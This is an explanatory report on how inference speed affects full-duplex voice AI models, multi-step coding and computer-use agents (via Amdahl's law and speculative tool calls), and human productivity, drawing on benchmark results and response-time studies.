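A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, as people can on a telephone but not on a walkie-talkie. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, previewed one in May 2026. The company's *Interaction Models* describes how the system works.

The model works in 200-millisecond slices. In each slice it takes in the latest sound, video and text, and then generates 200 milliseconds of output, which is mostly silence while the user is talking. The system doesn't need a separate detector for the end of a turn, because the model can start speaking, stop or stay quiet in any slice.

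The model must finish processing each 200-millisecond slice before the next one is due. If each slice took 250 milliseconds, the model would fall another 50 milliseconds behind each time, and after a minute of conversation it would be 15 seconds late. Ordinary inference software adds a fixed overhead to every request, which hardly matters for one long prompt but adds up with five tiny ones a second. Thinking Machines therefore keeps the conversation in the GPU's memory and appends each slice to it.

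The model that talks with the user, TML-Interaction-Small, has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion per token. When a request needs longer reasoning, a web search or another tool, it passes the whole conversation to a slower model in the background, a split similar to AgileThinker's. The fast model keeps talking and listening, and works the results into the conversation as they arrive.

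Thinking Machines compared its model with OpenAI's and Google's at their lowest and highest reasoning settings:

| Measure | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | GPT-Realtime-2, extra high | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking latency (s) | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Interaction quality (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 |
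| Instructions over several turns (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 26.8% | 36.1% |
| Spoken reasoning (Big Bench Audio) | 75.7%, or 96.5% with the background model | 71.8% | 96.6% (at high) | 71.3% | 96.6% |

The interaction score covers four situations in which sound overlaps with the model's speech: the user interrupts, the user says something like "mm-hm", the user talks to someone else, or other people speak in the background. The model should stop for an interruption and usually keep talking in the other three cases. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of test, which records whether the model responds to the overlap or resumes what it was saying, and how quickly it stops.

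Raising the reasoning effort delayed GPT-Realtime-2's replies by 0.45 seconds and Gemini's by 0.37, and improved each model's score on Audio MultiChallenge by about 10 points. These delays are shorter than those measured on Big Bench Audio, presumably because ordinary conversational turns need less thought. The extra reasoning did not make either model better at handling overlaps. GPT-Realtime-2's interaction score rose by one point, and Gemini's fell by nearly nine.

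TML-Interaction-Small started its replies in 0.40 seconds, a quarter of the time GPT-Realtime-2 took at its highest setting, but scored about five points lower on Audio MultiChallenge. Its 96.5% in spoken reasoning should be read with more caution. In the critical commentary *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, Goedecke points out that the fast model scores about 76% alone and that adding a strong reasoning model was an easy way to raise the result. A user with a hard question still has to wait for the background model after the system starts to speak, although the conversation can continue in the meantime.

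### What comes from speed and what from design

Among the turn-based models in the comparison, speed made little difference to the interaction score. GPT-Realtime-1.5 responded in 0.59 seconds, half the time of its successor at minimal effort, and scored 48.3 to the successor's 46.8. Gemini at minimal effort took 0.17 seconds longer than TML-Interaction-Small but scored more than 20 points lower. Qwen 3.5 Omni was the slowest, at 2.14 seconds, and scored lowest, at 39.0, so delay may matter somewhat. But most of Thinking Machines' lead appears to come from how its model listens and how the company trained it.

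Some tasks are impossible for a turn-based system at any speed. If a user asks one to count press-ups on camera, it may agree and then stay silent, because it responds only after someone speaks. Thinking Machines adapted several video tests to measure this. In one, the model had to count repeated movements aloud, and in another, say "start" and "stop" as a person began and finished an action. The OpenAI and Google models stayed silent or gave wrong answers, even with high reasoning effort.

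Speed becomes necessary once the design allows these tasks. If someone does a press-up every second and a half, a model that reacts two seconds late announces each one after the next has finished. A live translator that processes speech more slowly than the speaker talks falls further and further behind. Pike says the delay can be at most about 200 milliseconds if interruptions in both directions are to feel natural, while users tolerate about a second for a change on a screen. He says developers usually meet the limit for voice by using small models, which are much less capable than the best text models.

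Moshi, an earlier full-duplex model, responded in 0.13 seconds in Lin and colleagues' test but got almost everything wrong. Goedecke thinks Thinking Machines' real achievement is running such a large model in full duplex, with video as well as sound, since he considers full-duplex speech itself nothing new. He estimates that the company's model has 40 times as many total parameters as Moshi, and perhaps twice as many in use at once.

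The company has larger models, but says they are "currently too slow to serve in this setting". Faster inference would therefore make the system more intelligent as well as quicker, by letting a larger model finish within each slice. Under Erdil's square-root rule, doubling the speed would allow a model about four times as large, though the rule may not hold for a sparse model like this one.

Faster inference would not fix everything. Thinking Machines says the experience gets much worse without a good internet connection. Goedecke and Pike noticed awkward lags in the company's demonstration videos. Goedecke estimates that some last half a second and attributes them to the switch between taking in input and generating output, so even 200-millisecond slices may be too long.

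### Waiting on purpose

A voice model can reply too early. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) describes two versions of a voice model called Diffuplex. One version, which was also trained on fast-paced telephone conversations, took its turn much sooner but was worse at staying quiet when the user merely paused, because it had learned to react to silence. The other version waited until the user's words indicated that they had finished.

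This makes a low average delay an unreliable measure of quality. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) therefore also measures how far the timing of each reply is from that of a human reply at the same point in the conversation, so a model can lose points for answering too soon. The benchmark counts being slow to stop talking as good when the user has only murmured agreement, and as bad when the user is interrupting.

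Speak, which offers language lessons, had similar results with one of OpenAI's full-duplex models. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the model gave learners more time to think and interrupted them almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did. When a learner is searching for a word, a tutor that responds later is better. A fast model makes this easier because it can wait for more evidence that the learner has finished speaking and still answer promptly.

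### Full-duplex models in wide use

OpenAI put this kind of model, GPT-Live, into ChatGPT in July 2026. It listens and speaks at the same time, and at launch it passed harder questions to GPT-5.5 in the background. Users choose between instant answers and medium or high reasoning effort. *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* explains that OpenAI removed the separate turn detector and sends the background work along its own path so that this work does not delay speech.

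Developers have been able to build on GPT-Live-1 since September, for $0.05 a minute plus the cost of the background model they choose. They can pair it with GPT-6 Astra for difficult customer problems or with a cheaper model for routine bookings. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. The two models differ in design, training and speed, so we can't tell from this gain how much each contributed.

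Google's Gemini 3.8 Live followed on 15 September, along with a version called Extended Thinking. They scored 82.6 on Artificial Analysis' Speech to Speech Index, just ahead of GPT-Live-1 at 81.5, which was followed by Astra (Blake, 2026, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*). When introduced in June, the index gave equal weight to spoken reasoning, conversational behaviour and completing tasks for a caller (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A high score can therefore come from better reasoning as well as better timing.

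Some developers still use the older chain of separate parts. ElevenLabs, a speech company, built its October 2026 voice models on one, according to *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026). A chain lets a developer replace one part without retraining the rest. If each part starts work before the previous one finishes, the delays overlap instead of simply adding up.

### Delay and task success

Users dislike long delays. Maslych and colleagues had 54 people talk to nine characters in virtual reality, such as a hotel receptionist, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. As their favourite, 31 people picked a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds, compared with the 18 expected by chance, and 33 picked one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. The longest delay also made the characters seem less competent, even though the same language model wrote all the replies.

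When a character filled the silence by touching its chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see", people rated its response as quicker at the two longer delays. A loading icon with a sound had no significant effect. The fillers did not significantly improve ratings of competence or engagement.

The study measured people's opinions, not whether they got more done. Its shortest delay was seven times the usual gap between speakers in human conversation, so it can't show whether cutting the delay from 1.5 seconds to 0.2 would matter.

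Artificial Analysis does record task success. In its Speech Agent Arena, people hold live conversations with voice models to do things like book a dental appointment or order food, and choose the one they prefer without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis' *Ranking da Speech Agent Arena*, an early version of the leaderboard, has these models at the top:

| Model | Preference rating (Elo) | Tasks completed |
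|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 1046 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 1014 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1000 | 85.1% |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 944 | 89.4% |

Of these four models, the one people liked best completed fewer tasks than the one they liked least. Gemini at minimal effort has a 102-point lead over the August 2025 model, which means it would win about 64% of direct comparisons, but it completed 15 percentage points fewer tasks. How much people like a conversation therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the model completes the task. These models differ in much more than speed, however, so the table can't show how delay affects task success.

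Comparing Gemini's two settings is the closest to a fair test, because they differ only in how much the model thinks. The quicker setting did slightly better on both measures, but the margins of error overlap. Neither faster replies nor more reasoning made a clear difference on these simple errands.

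## Agents that take many steps in sequence

An agent that fixes a bug in a large program may call its model dozens of times. It usually can't start a step until the previous one finishes, so delays at each step add up. A model that generates text 14 times as fast rarely makes the whole agent 14 times as fast, because generation is only part of each step.

### Where the time goes

At each step of an agent loop, the model reads the task and the history so far, then writes a tool call, such as a command to run the program's tests. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the history, and the model decides again. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) adds the tool delays to the usual latency formula. With waits for a person's permission included as well, the time for a task is the sum over all its steps of:

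step time = time to first token + output tokens ÷ generation speed + tool time + approval time

The network delay is part of the time to first token. If the model calls several tools at once, only the slowest counts.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, provide realistic values. They collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their everyday work. A request led to an average of 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. The model wrote surprisingly little each time. The median Codex step produced 184 tokens, which take 3.0 seconds at the median speed of 61 tokens per second. The wait for the first token was about as long, at 3.1 seconds, and the median tool call took 0.3 seconds. A task with 50 such steps and no approvals would take:

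| | Standard speed (s) | Generation 14 times faster (s) | First-token wait also halved (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for first tokens | 155 | 155 | 78 |
| Generating | 150 | 11 | 11 |
| Running tools | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 320 | 181 | 103 |

Generating 14 times faster makes this task only 1.8 times as fast. A chatbot user waits for a first token once per question, but the agent waits 50 times. (Hardware that generates faster may also shorten this wait, which would help more than the middle column suggests.)

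AI companies have started to work on reducing the delay caused by agents' repeated requests to servers. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) explains that Codex makes dozens of requests to OpenAI's servers to fix one bug, which can add up to minutes of waiting. According to InfoQ (2026), a software news site, these round trips became a dominant source of delay as inference got faster. For GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, OpenAI kept a single connection open instead of making a new request at every step. Together with other changes, this cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and the time to first token by half. Developments Today's *Why Faster Agent Loops Matter* cites OpenAI's figure that the whole loop became roughly 40% faster.

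Time spent on approvals is harder to measure. Codex logs both the full duration of a tool call and the time the tool ran. Across 250,000 calls, Zhu and colleagues found a difference of 78 hours out of 418. The gap was usually a fraction of a second but reached 10 seconds or more in the slowest 1% of calls, probably because some commands needed approval from a person or an automatic check. People's reading, thinking and typing between requests took up 92% of session time, partly because some sessions stayed open for days, while generation took 3%. Even an infinitely fast model would barely have shortened these sessions, though it could have considerably shortened the waits within them.

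### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the general rule in 1967, when the question was how much extra processors could speed up a program. Suppose a task originally takes one unit of time. Generation takes a share p of it, and everything else takes 1 − p. If generation becomes k times faster, its share shrinks to p ÷ k and the rest stays as it was, so the new time is (1 − p) + p ÷ k. The overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

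S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

As k grows without limit, p ÷ k approaches 0 and S approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). If generation takes 80% of the time, even infinitely fast generation would make the task only five times as fast.

Alderson gives a rough example of a turn that takes 65 seconds: 40 of inference, 15 of tool calls and 10 of human review. A model five times as fast cuts the inference to 8 seconds and the turn to 33, so the turn is only about twice as fast. Even if inference took no time, the turn would still take 25 seconds, making it 2.6 times as fast.

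### What the GPT-5.6 Sol timings imply

The formula also works backwards. If k and S are known, the share of time that generation originally took is:

p = (1 − 1 ÷ S) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ k)

Cerebras has published two overall speedups for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, the version that runs on its wafers. It completed tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal, financial and engineering documents, 5.6 times faster than the standard version. On Humanity's Last Exam, where generation makes up more of the work, Cerebras reports a speedup of 6.9. OpenAI puts the difference in processing speed at up to 14 times. Because that is a maximum, the table also shows the results for a true ratio of 10:

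| Test | Measured speedup | Generation's original share, if 14 times faster | Limit at infinite speed | Generation's original share, if 10 times faster | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 5.6 | 88% | 8.7 | 91% | 11.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.9 | 92% | 12.6 | 95% | 20.0 |

If generation was 14 times faster, an hour of GDPval work originally consisted of about 53 minutes of generation and 7 minutes of everything else. The faster model cuts generation to less than 4 minutes, so the other 7 minutes make up nearly two thirds of the new total. Doubling the generation speed, to 28 times the original, would raise the overall speedup only from 5.6 to 6.8.

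The assumed ratio barely affects the shares but greatly affects the limits. On the exam, generation's share rises only from 92% to 95%, while the limit rises from 12.6 to 20. If the true ratio was 7, the share would be 99.8% and the limit above 400. The timings are therefore good evidence that generation took most of the time on these tasks, but weak evidence about how much more an even faster model could gain.

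The GDPval result is the more reliable of the two. Er reports that Cerebras ran both versions on 31 July 2026, at medium reasoning effort and inside Codex, and found no loss of quality. But Cerebras sells the hardware, and it chose a sample of tasks on which the two versions matched in quality. Cerebras doesn't say outright which slower system it used for comparison on the exam. The context suggests the standard version of Sol. However, Er describes another test in which Sol Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, which is also a ratio of about seven. If the 6.9 comes from comparing two different models, the calculation doesn't apply to it, because the models may have written different numbers of tokens.

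### How much time agents spend outside the model

Several studies have timed the parts of the loop. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing, and *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did the same for newer models. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with open models on five benchmarks, and *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software repair tasks. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared coding with web search and with answering questions from a local library. *JS²* (2026) covers web search and short programming problems.

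The last column below applies Amdahl's law to each measurement, supposing that the model's part takes no time at all:

| Work | Time outside the model | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems (*JS²*) | 0.1% | about 770 |
| Computer use, two agents from 2025 | 1–3% | 30–94 |
| Computer use, GPT-6 Astra at low effort | at least 14% | 7 |
| Five benchmarks, open models | 2–29% | 3.5–50 |
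| Web search (*JS²*) | 28–40% | 2.5–3.5 |
| Coding, three benchmarks (Choi) | 39% | 2.6 |
| Software repair, without start-up | 20–35% | 2.9–5.1 |
| Software repair, with start-up | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Web search (Choi) | 60% | 1.7 |
| Questions from a local library (Choi) | 62% | 1.6 |
| Developers' everyday coding requests (*TraceLab*) | 60% | 1.7 |

The type of work explains much of this range. A short Python function takes a moment to test, while the test suite of a large project can run for minutes. The same tools also take up a larger share of the time when the model is faster, which may be why Choi and colleagues, who used Google's fast Gemini 3 Flash, found a larger share of time spent outside the model in web search than *JS²* did. Start-up accounts for the difference between the two rows on software repair. Preparing the isolated environment and launching the agent took 31–48%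 of the total time, but an operator could do that in advance.

A few slow tool calls also take up most of the tool time. In the developers' sessions, calls longer than a minute were 4% of all calls but took 85% of the time spent in tools. The 60% in the table is a share of the agents' total working hours, so long requests dominate it. The median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time per request was only 0.3 seconds. A faster model would therefore speed up most of these developers' requests a great deal, but the longest ones only a little. *SPORK* (2026) found the same imbalance on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, where the median tool call took 1.2 seconds but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more.

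The figures for computer use in 2025 need a different correction. Agent S2 spent 87% of its time on planning and checking, and GTA1 spent 97%. Screenshots and mouse or keyboard actions took only 3% and 1%. Abhyankar and colleagues found that most of the time in the model calls for planning and checking went to reading the prompt, which contained the screenshots and notes from every earlier step. As the prompt grew, later steps took up to three times as long as early ones. Generating tokens faster would not have shortened the reading, so the limits of 30 and 94 apply only to a model that also reads instantly.

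Caching removes most of this reading. If the chips keep a record of the earlier text, the model only has to process the new text at each step. Yuan and colleagues found that with effective caching, generation took 91–98.6% of the model's time. When they ran too many agents at once for the cache to fit in memory, the share of text served from it fell from about 98% to 17–27%, and generation slowed by up to 66%.

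### Can a faster model only double or triple an agent's speed?

Nate, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told a 2026 conference that an infinitely fast model would make agents only two to three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this much-repeated estimate is correct if everything outside the model takes between a third and a half of an agent's running time.

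That estimate fits the coding benchmarks in the table and some of the web searches, but it is not a general limit, since Sol Ultrafast has already reached a speedup of 5.6 on GDPval, well above it. The estimate is too high for the developers' requests taken together, where the limit is 1.7. *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026) cites another study in which tools took 35–61% of the time, which gives limits from 2.9 down to 1.6.

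The estimate also takes today's tools as given, but Dean calls for rebuilding them in Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*. He says programmers rarely worry about how long a compiler takes to start, but the delay matters to an agent that works much faster than a person. Faster tools and faster models also make each other more valuable. Suppose tools take 60% of the time and generation takes 40%. Making generation 14 times faster makes the whole task 1.6 times faster, and making the tools twice as fast makes it 1.4 times faster. Doing both makes it 3.0 times faster, because once generation takes little of the time, halving the tool time nearly halves the total.

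A faster tool can make an agent slower if the model isn't used to it. Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, instead of the usual two to three seconds. For GPT-6 Astra at low effort, it cut the computer's share of an average task from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. That alone would have shortened the task from 89.5 seconds to 77, but it took 99. Some screenshots arrived before the application had responded. After choosing "Save As", for example, the agent saw no dialog box and had to ask for another screenshot 5.8 seconds later. Waiting about a tenth of a second would have been enough, but current models don't choose their waits well.

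Faster replies can cause a similar problem when many agents share a machine. Choi and colleagues found that the agents then run more of their tools at the same time and compete for the processor. This slows the rest of the work, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that it takes as long as before.

Running tools in parallel has helped little so far. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 212 very long coding runs, which averaged 242 steps and 9,315 seconds (about 2.6 hours) of tool time. Running calls from the same step in parallel saved only 54 seconds per run, since fewer than 10% of steps contained more than one call. Dividing the work among several agents can help more. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams gained the most speed when their subtasks were independent and almost none when each subtask depended on the one before. Even with independent subtasks,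 they gained less than Amdahl's law allows.

An agent can also save time by taking fewer steps. Letting GPT-6 Astra, at its extra-high setting, request several actions in one reply cut its average task time on the original OSWorld computer-use test from 183 seconds to 127, and its score stayed at 91.6%.

### Starting tools on a guess

A system can also start a tool before the main model calls it. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes a system that sends the prompt to the main model and a much smaller one at the same time. When the small model generates a tool call, the system starts the tool immediately. If the main model later makes the same call, the result is ready or the tool is already running.

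Suppose the main model takes 10 seconds to choose a tool call, the small model takes 1 second to guess it, and the tool takes 8 seconds to run. A correct guess cuts the step from 18 seconds to 10, because the tool finishes while the main model is still writing. If the main model also took only 1 second, the guess would save no time. The method can never save more time than the main model takes to choose the call, so it becomes less useful as models get faster.

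*TomasuLLM* avoids this limit by predicting several steps ahead while an earlier tool is still running. One model predicts the next tool call, and another predicts its result so that the following call can be predicted too. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the files. The system keeps the result only if the main model later makes that call and the files the call read have not changed. It never runs edits, restarts of a shared service or final submissions in advance. The method made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 software repair tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks. In 4,010 audited checks, it never accepted a wrong result.

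The time saved by guessing depends on which calls the system guesses correctly. A guess with a 90% chance of saving 0.3 seconds saves 0.27 seconds on average, while one with a 20% chance of saving a minute saves 12 seconds. *AOSpec* (2026) chooses guesses by their expected time savings and cuts total time on command-line tasks by 12–33%. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), the share of correct guesses rose from about 28% to over 50% as the system learned from earlier tasks, though it only started actions with no lasting effects.

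*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* lets the large model skip some decisions. A small model carries out familiar sequences of tool calls, and the system may accept the finished steps without having the large model choose them too. This cut the time by 19% on a set of telecom customer service tasks with no loss in score. Unlike *TomasuLLM*'s method, it is approximate, so it could change what the agent does on other tasks.

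These savings are small next to a 14-fold increase in generation speed, but they come out of the time that faster generation leaves untouched.

### When finishing sooner means achieving more

If an agent has a fixed time to work, it can use a faster model to try more things. A coding agent typically edits the program, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. If generation takes g minutes per cycle and the tests take t, the number of cycles that fit into T minutes is:

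cycles = T ÷ (g ÷ k + t)

An agent that spends 3 minutes generating and 1 minute running tests in each cycle completes 15 cycles in an hour. If generation is 14 times faster, it completes 49. If the tests take 10 minutes, the same speedup raises the number of complete cycles only from 4 to 5.

Extra cycles help if each one has a real chance of success. If every cycle had an independent 5% chance of fixing the bug, 15 cycles would succeed 54% of the time and 49 cycles 92%. But real attempts are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem tends to repeat its mistake. In *AgentCgroup*, agents ran the same test command at least three times in a row on 85% of the tasks with one model and 97% with the other, and once ran it 56 times in a row. Some agents never recover, and a faster model would only make them fail sooner. In a study by Yuan and colleagues, the open model Gemma,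 with its reasoning turned off, attempted 2,757 file edits on a set of data analysis tasks. More than 95% of the edits failed, and one run went on for 786 turns.

Using the extra speed to think more at each step can work better. With reasoning turned on, Gemma averaged 18 turns on the same tasks instead of 109. Aggarwal and colleagues saw a similar effect on OSWorld when they raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview's effort from low to medium. Tokens per task rose from about 1,600 to 4,100, but model calls fell from 56 to 33 and the average time fell from 492 seconds to 268. The score rose from 34% to 58%. The extra reasoning saved time even without a faster model, because the agent made fewer useless attempts.

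On harder tasks, more reasoning usually takes longer. GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld 2.0 give a rough idea of the possible gain:

| Reasoning effort | Average time per task | Score | Overall speedup needed to match medium's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | about 14 minutes | 67.2% | none |
| High | 15 minutes | 75.0% | 1.1 |
| Extra high | 21 minutes | 76.9% | 1.5 |

A user who can wait an average of about 14 minutes per task would gain nearly 8 points if the whole loop ran 10% faster, and only 2 more if it ran 50% faster. On the original OSWorld, medium effort already scores within 2 points of extra high, so the same speedup would add very little.

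None of these studies gave the same agent equal working time at two generation speeds and compared how much it achieved. Cerebras did roughly the reverse, matching the quality of the work and comparing the time. *TomasuLLM* comes closer. Its agents made the same progress 1.27 times as fast across 18 long coding sessions, but it sped up the tools, not the model. Ma and colleagues fixed the time in their text adventures, but their faster models were also smaller. The case that a faster model achieves more on long tasks therefore combines two separate findings. The GDPval timings imply that faster generation lets a model produce more tokens in the same time, and McFadyen and colleagues found that more tokens can raise success rates.

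## Faster responses and new kinds of use

Extra speed may allow new uses of a model, as well as adding comfort for people at a keyboard, who can usually wait for an answer. When OpenAI introduced Ultrafast in August 2026, it said that "new kinds of work become possible" once a fast model is also a strong one.

Three arguments support this view. First, people stay with a task if replies come quickly enough. Second, they can try more ideas in a day because each attempt takes less time. Third, software can make hundreds of very fast model calls within a single interaction, for example to re-sort a list every time the user presses a key.

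### Staying with the task

The argument about attention is much older than language models. Robert Miller, a psychologist at IBM, made it in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968). People solving a problem hold their goal and partial results in short-term memory, and they can forget these while waiting. Miller expected mental efficiency to drop suddenly once a delay passed certain lengths. On some tasks, he thought, a ten-second wait might be as bad as a one-minute wait, because the person would already be thinking about something else.

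Miller's general rule was that a delay of more than two seconds should come only after the person has finished a step, such as finding a telephone number before dialling it. He allowed 0.1 seconds for a key to respond, two seconds for a routine request, five for a complex one, and up to a minute for loading a day's work. He called these figures his "best calculated guesses" and wanted researchers to check them in real work.

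IBM later published measurements in a brochure, *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time*, by Doherty and Thadhani (1982). It includes these figures for programmers typing commands at a terminal:

| Computer's response time (s) | User's time before the next command (s) | Commands per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 17.0 | 180 |
| 2.0 | 15.3 | 208 |
| 1.0 | 13.3 | 252 |
| 0.6 | 12.3 | 279 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 371 |

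Between the first row and the last, the time per command falls by 10.3 seconds. Only 2.7 of those seconds come from the computer responding faster, and the other 7.6 come from users entering their next command sooner. Doherty's explanation, which resembles Miller's, is that people have a series of actions in mind and a delay can force them to work it out again.

The brochure's figures from the US National Institutes of Health fit this pattern. As a computer there became overloaded, its typical response time rose from about half a second to four seconds, and the average session grew from 32 minutes to 48. A session contained about 90 commands, so the extra waiting explains only about 5 of the 16 added minutes. (Two larger jobs per session, which ran in the background, may explain some of the rest.)

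This evidence has weaknesses. The brochure doesn't mention random assignment, so people who got quick responses may have been entering easier commands. IBM also sold the larger computers that the brochure encouraged customers to buy.

Liu and Heer (2014) reported a controlled experiment in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*. Sixteen people explored two large datasets with linked charts and said aloud what they noticed. For one of the datasets, the software added half a second to each operation. Highlighting the same data across several charts then took 520 milliseconds instead of 20, and zooming took 1.5 seconds instead of 1.

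With the delay, people covered less of the data and made fewer observations, generalizations and hypotheses per minute. They also highlighted less often, but the change in zooming was too small to be clear. People who had the delay in their first session also made fewer observations in the second, after the delay was removed. Liu and Heer counted the remarks without judging their quality, so the study shows that people explored more at the higher speed, but not whether they reached better conclusions.

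Six of the sixteen participants noticed no difference in speed between the sessions, and fifteen thought the delay had not affected how they worked. People can therefore be wrong about how speed affects their work.

In a later experiment, showing rough results early avoided much of the harm caused by delay. *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) compared charts that appeared almost instantly, charts that appeared after 6 or 12 seconds, and charts that showed a rough result early and refined it over the same 6 or 12 seconds. Long waits with no chart hurt exploration, but the rough early charts worked about as well as the instant ones on several key measures, including insights per minute. A chatbot that displays its answer word by word similarly gives the user something to read before the answer is complete, but the user still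 sees nothing useful while the model generates hidden reasoning.

### Threshold or steady improvement

If people lost concentration once a delay passed a particular limit, a small speedup that brought responses under it could matter more than a much larger one that didn't. Many web designers believe in such a limit, the "Doherty threshold" of 400 milliseconds. *Doherty Threshold* (2015), a blog post by a web developer who heard of it in the television drama *Halt and Catch Fire*, bases the figure on a chart in the IBM brochure, though the brochure does not state a limit.

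Its figures don't establish a threshold either. At a true threshold, performance would jump from one fairly level stretch to another. In the table above, performance improves at every step. The last step is the steepest, but with no measurement between 0.6 and 0.3 seconds, it could be a jump or part of a smooth curve.

Another test in the brochure covers the gap. Engineers at four IBM laboratories planned the wiring of a circuit card at response times from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds. Each tenth of a second saved shortened the task by an average of 4.5 minutes in one laboratory and 3.6 minutes in another. These averages could hide a jump, but the brochure reports nothing special at 0.4 seconds.

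Later research also suggests that the change is gradual. Battle (2017) found in a doctoral thesis that longer delays do more harm to people's strategies for exploring data, and that people who already know the subject are harmed most. Jaspan and Green report in *Understanding and Measuring Developer Productivity* that even modest improvements in build time at Google (the time a computer takes to turn edited code into a working program) were associated with about 5% higher ratings of speed and productivity. Developers also returned to their task sooner.

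Each person can switch tasks suddenly even though the share of people who switch rises smoothly with the delay. One person may open their email after 5 seconds and another after 40, and the same person may wait longer for the answer to a hard question.

Developers who switch tasks while waiting may lose far more time to the switch than to the wait. LinkedIn's *Productivity Concepts*, a guide for its engineers, says that developers turn to something else after roughly 30 to 60 seconds and may need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from a long enough interruption. If so, cutting a one-minute wait to six seconds could save more than ten minutes. LinkedIn offers these numbers as guidance and cites no measurements for them.

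A partial speedup could make things worse. Boucsein's *Forty Years of Research on System Response Times* reports that researchers in 1968 advised making waits either too short to interrupt the work or long enough for another task. Someone who used to start an agent and attend a meeting while it ran may gain little if the agent now takes two minutes.

Today's reasoning models often take longer than any limit Miller proposed for ordinary requests. GPT-6 Astra at high effort takes about 37 seconds to begin answering, and an eightfold speedup of the whole wait would bring that below five. If the older research carries over to AI, this would keep many people from leaving.

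Using AI has not clearly reduced how often developers switch between activities so far. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found from logs that developers who used AI tools switched slightly more often over time, while those who didn't use them switched slightly less. Of the developers surveyed, 53% noticed no change. The study didn't vary how fast the tools replied, so it can't show whether slow responses were the cause.

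### Trying more ideas

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in *The Value of AI's Speed Is Underrated* that a team able to test 20 ideas a month can do very different things from a team that tests one. Most of his examples compare AI with slow human processes, such as loan approvals that take days when AI could cut them to minutes. A model running at ordinary speed would provide most of that benefit.

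OpenAI applies the argument to the speed of the model itself. Its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. The company says it sees this becoming several rounds within a working day with Ultrafast.

The number of rounds that fit in a day depends on the people as well as the model. Suppose a run takes eight hours, and the researcher then needs an hour to study the results and plan the next one. If the run became 5.6 times faster, the speedup Cerebras measured for Sol on professional tasks, it would take 86 minutes. A nine-hour day would then hold three complete rounds instead of one, and even instant runs would allow only nine. If the researcher needed three hours between runs, the day would hold two rounds at the faster speed and three with instant runs. Faster text generation would also do little to shorten an experiment that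 spends most of its time training another model.

People seem to make more attempts when feedback comes sooner. *Online and Interactive Bayesian Inference Debugging* (2025) tested a tool that gives programmers feedback on a statistical program while it runs. On three tasks, people with the tool started an average of 4.3, 4.3 and 5.8 runs, compared with 2.5, 2.3 and 2.3 for people without it. Those with the tool also cancelled more runs early, presumably because they could see that something was wrong.

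More runs don't guarantee a better result, but the IBM brochure describes a case where quality also improved. IBM's laboratory in Portsmouth, England, cut the response time for one software project from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. The programmers explored more solutions than usual and finished the project with 18.7 months of labour instead of the estimated 30.8. They produced 58% more per month than on a similar project six months earlier, and had less than half as many faults in the same amount of software. But each programmer also got their own terminal, and a comparison of two projects can't show how much of the gain came from speed.

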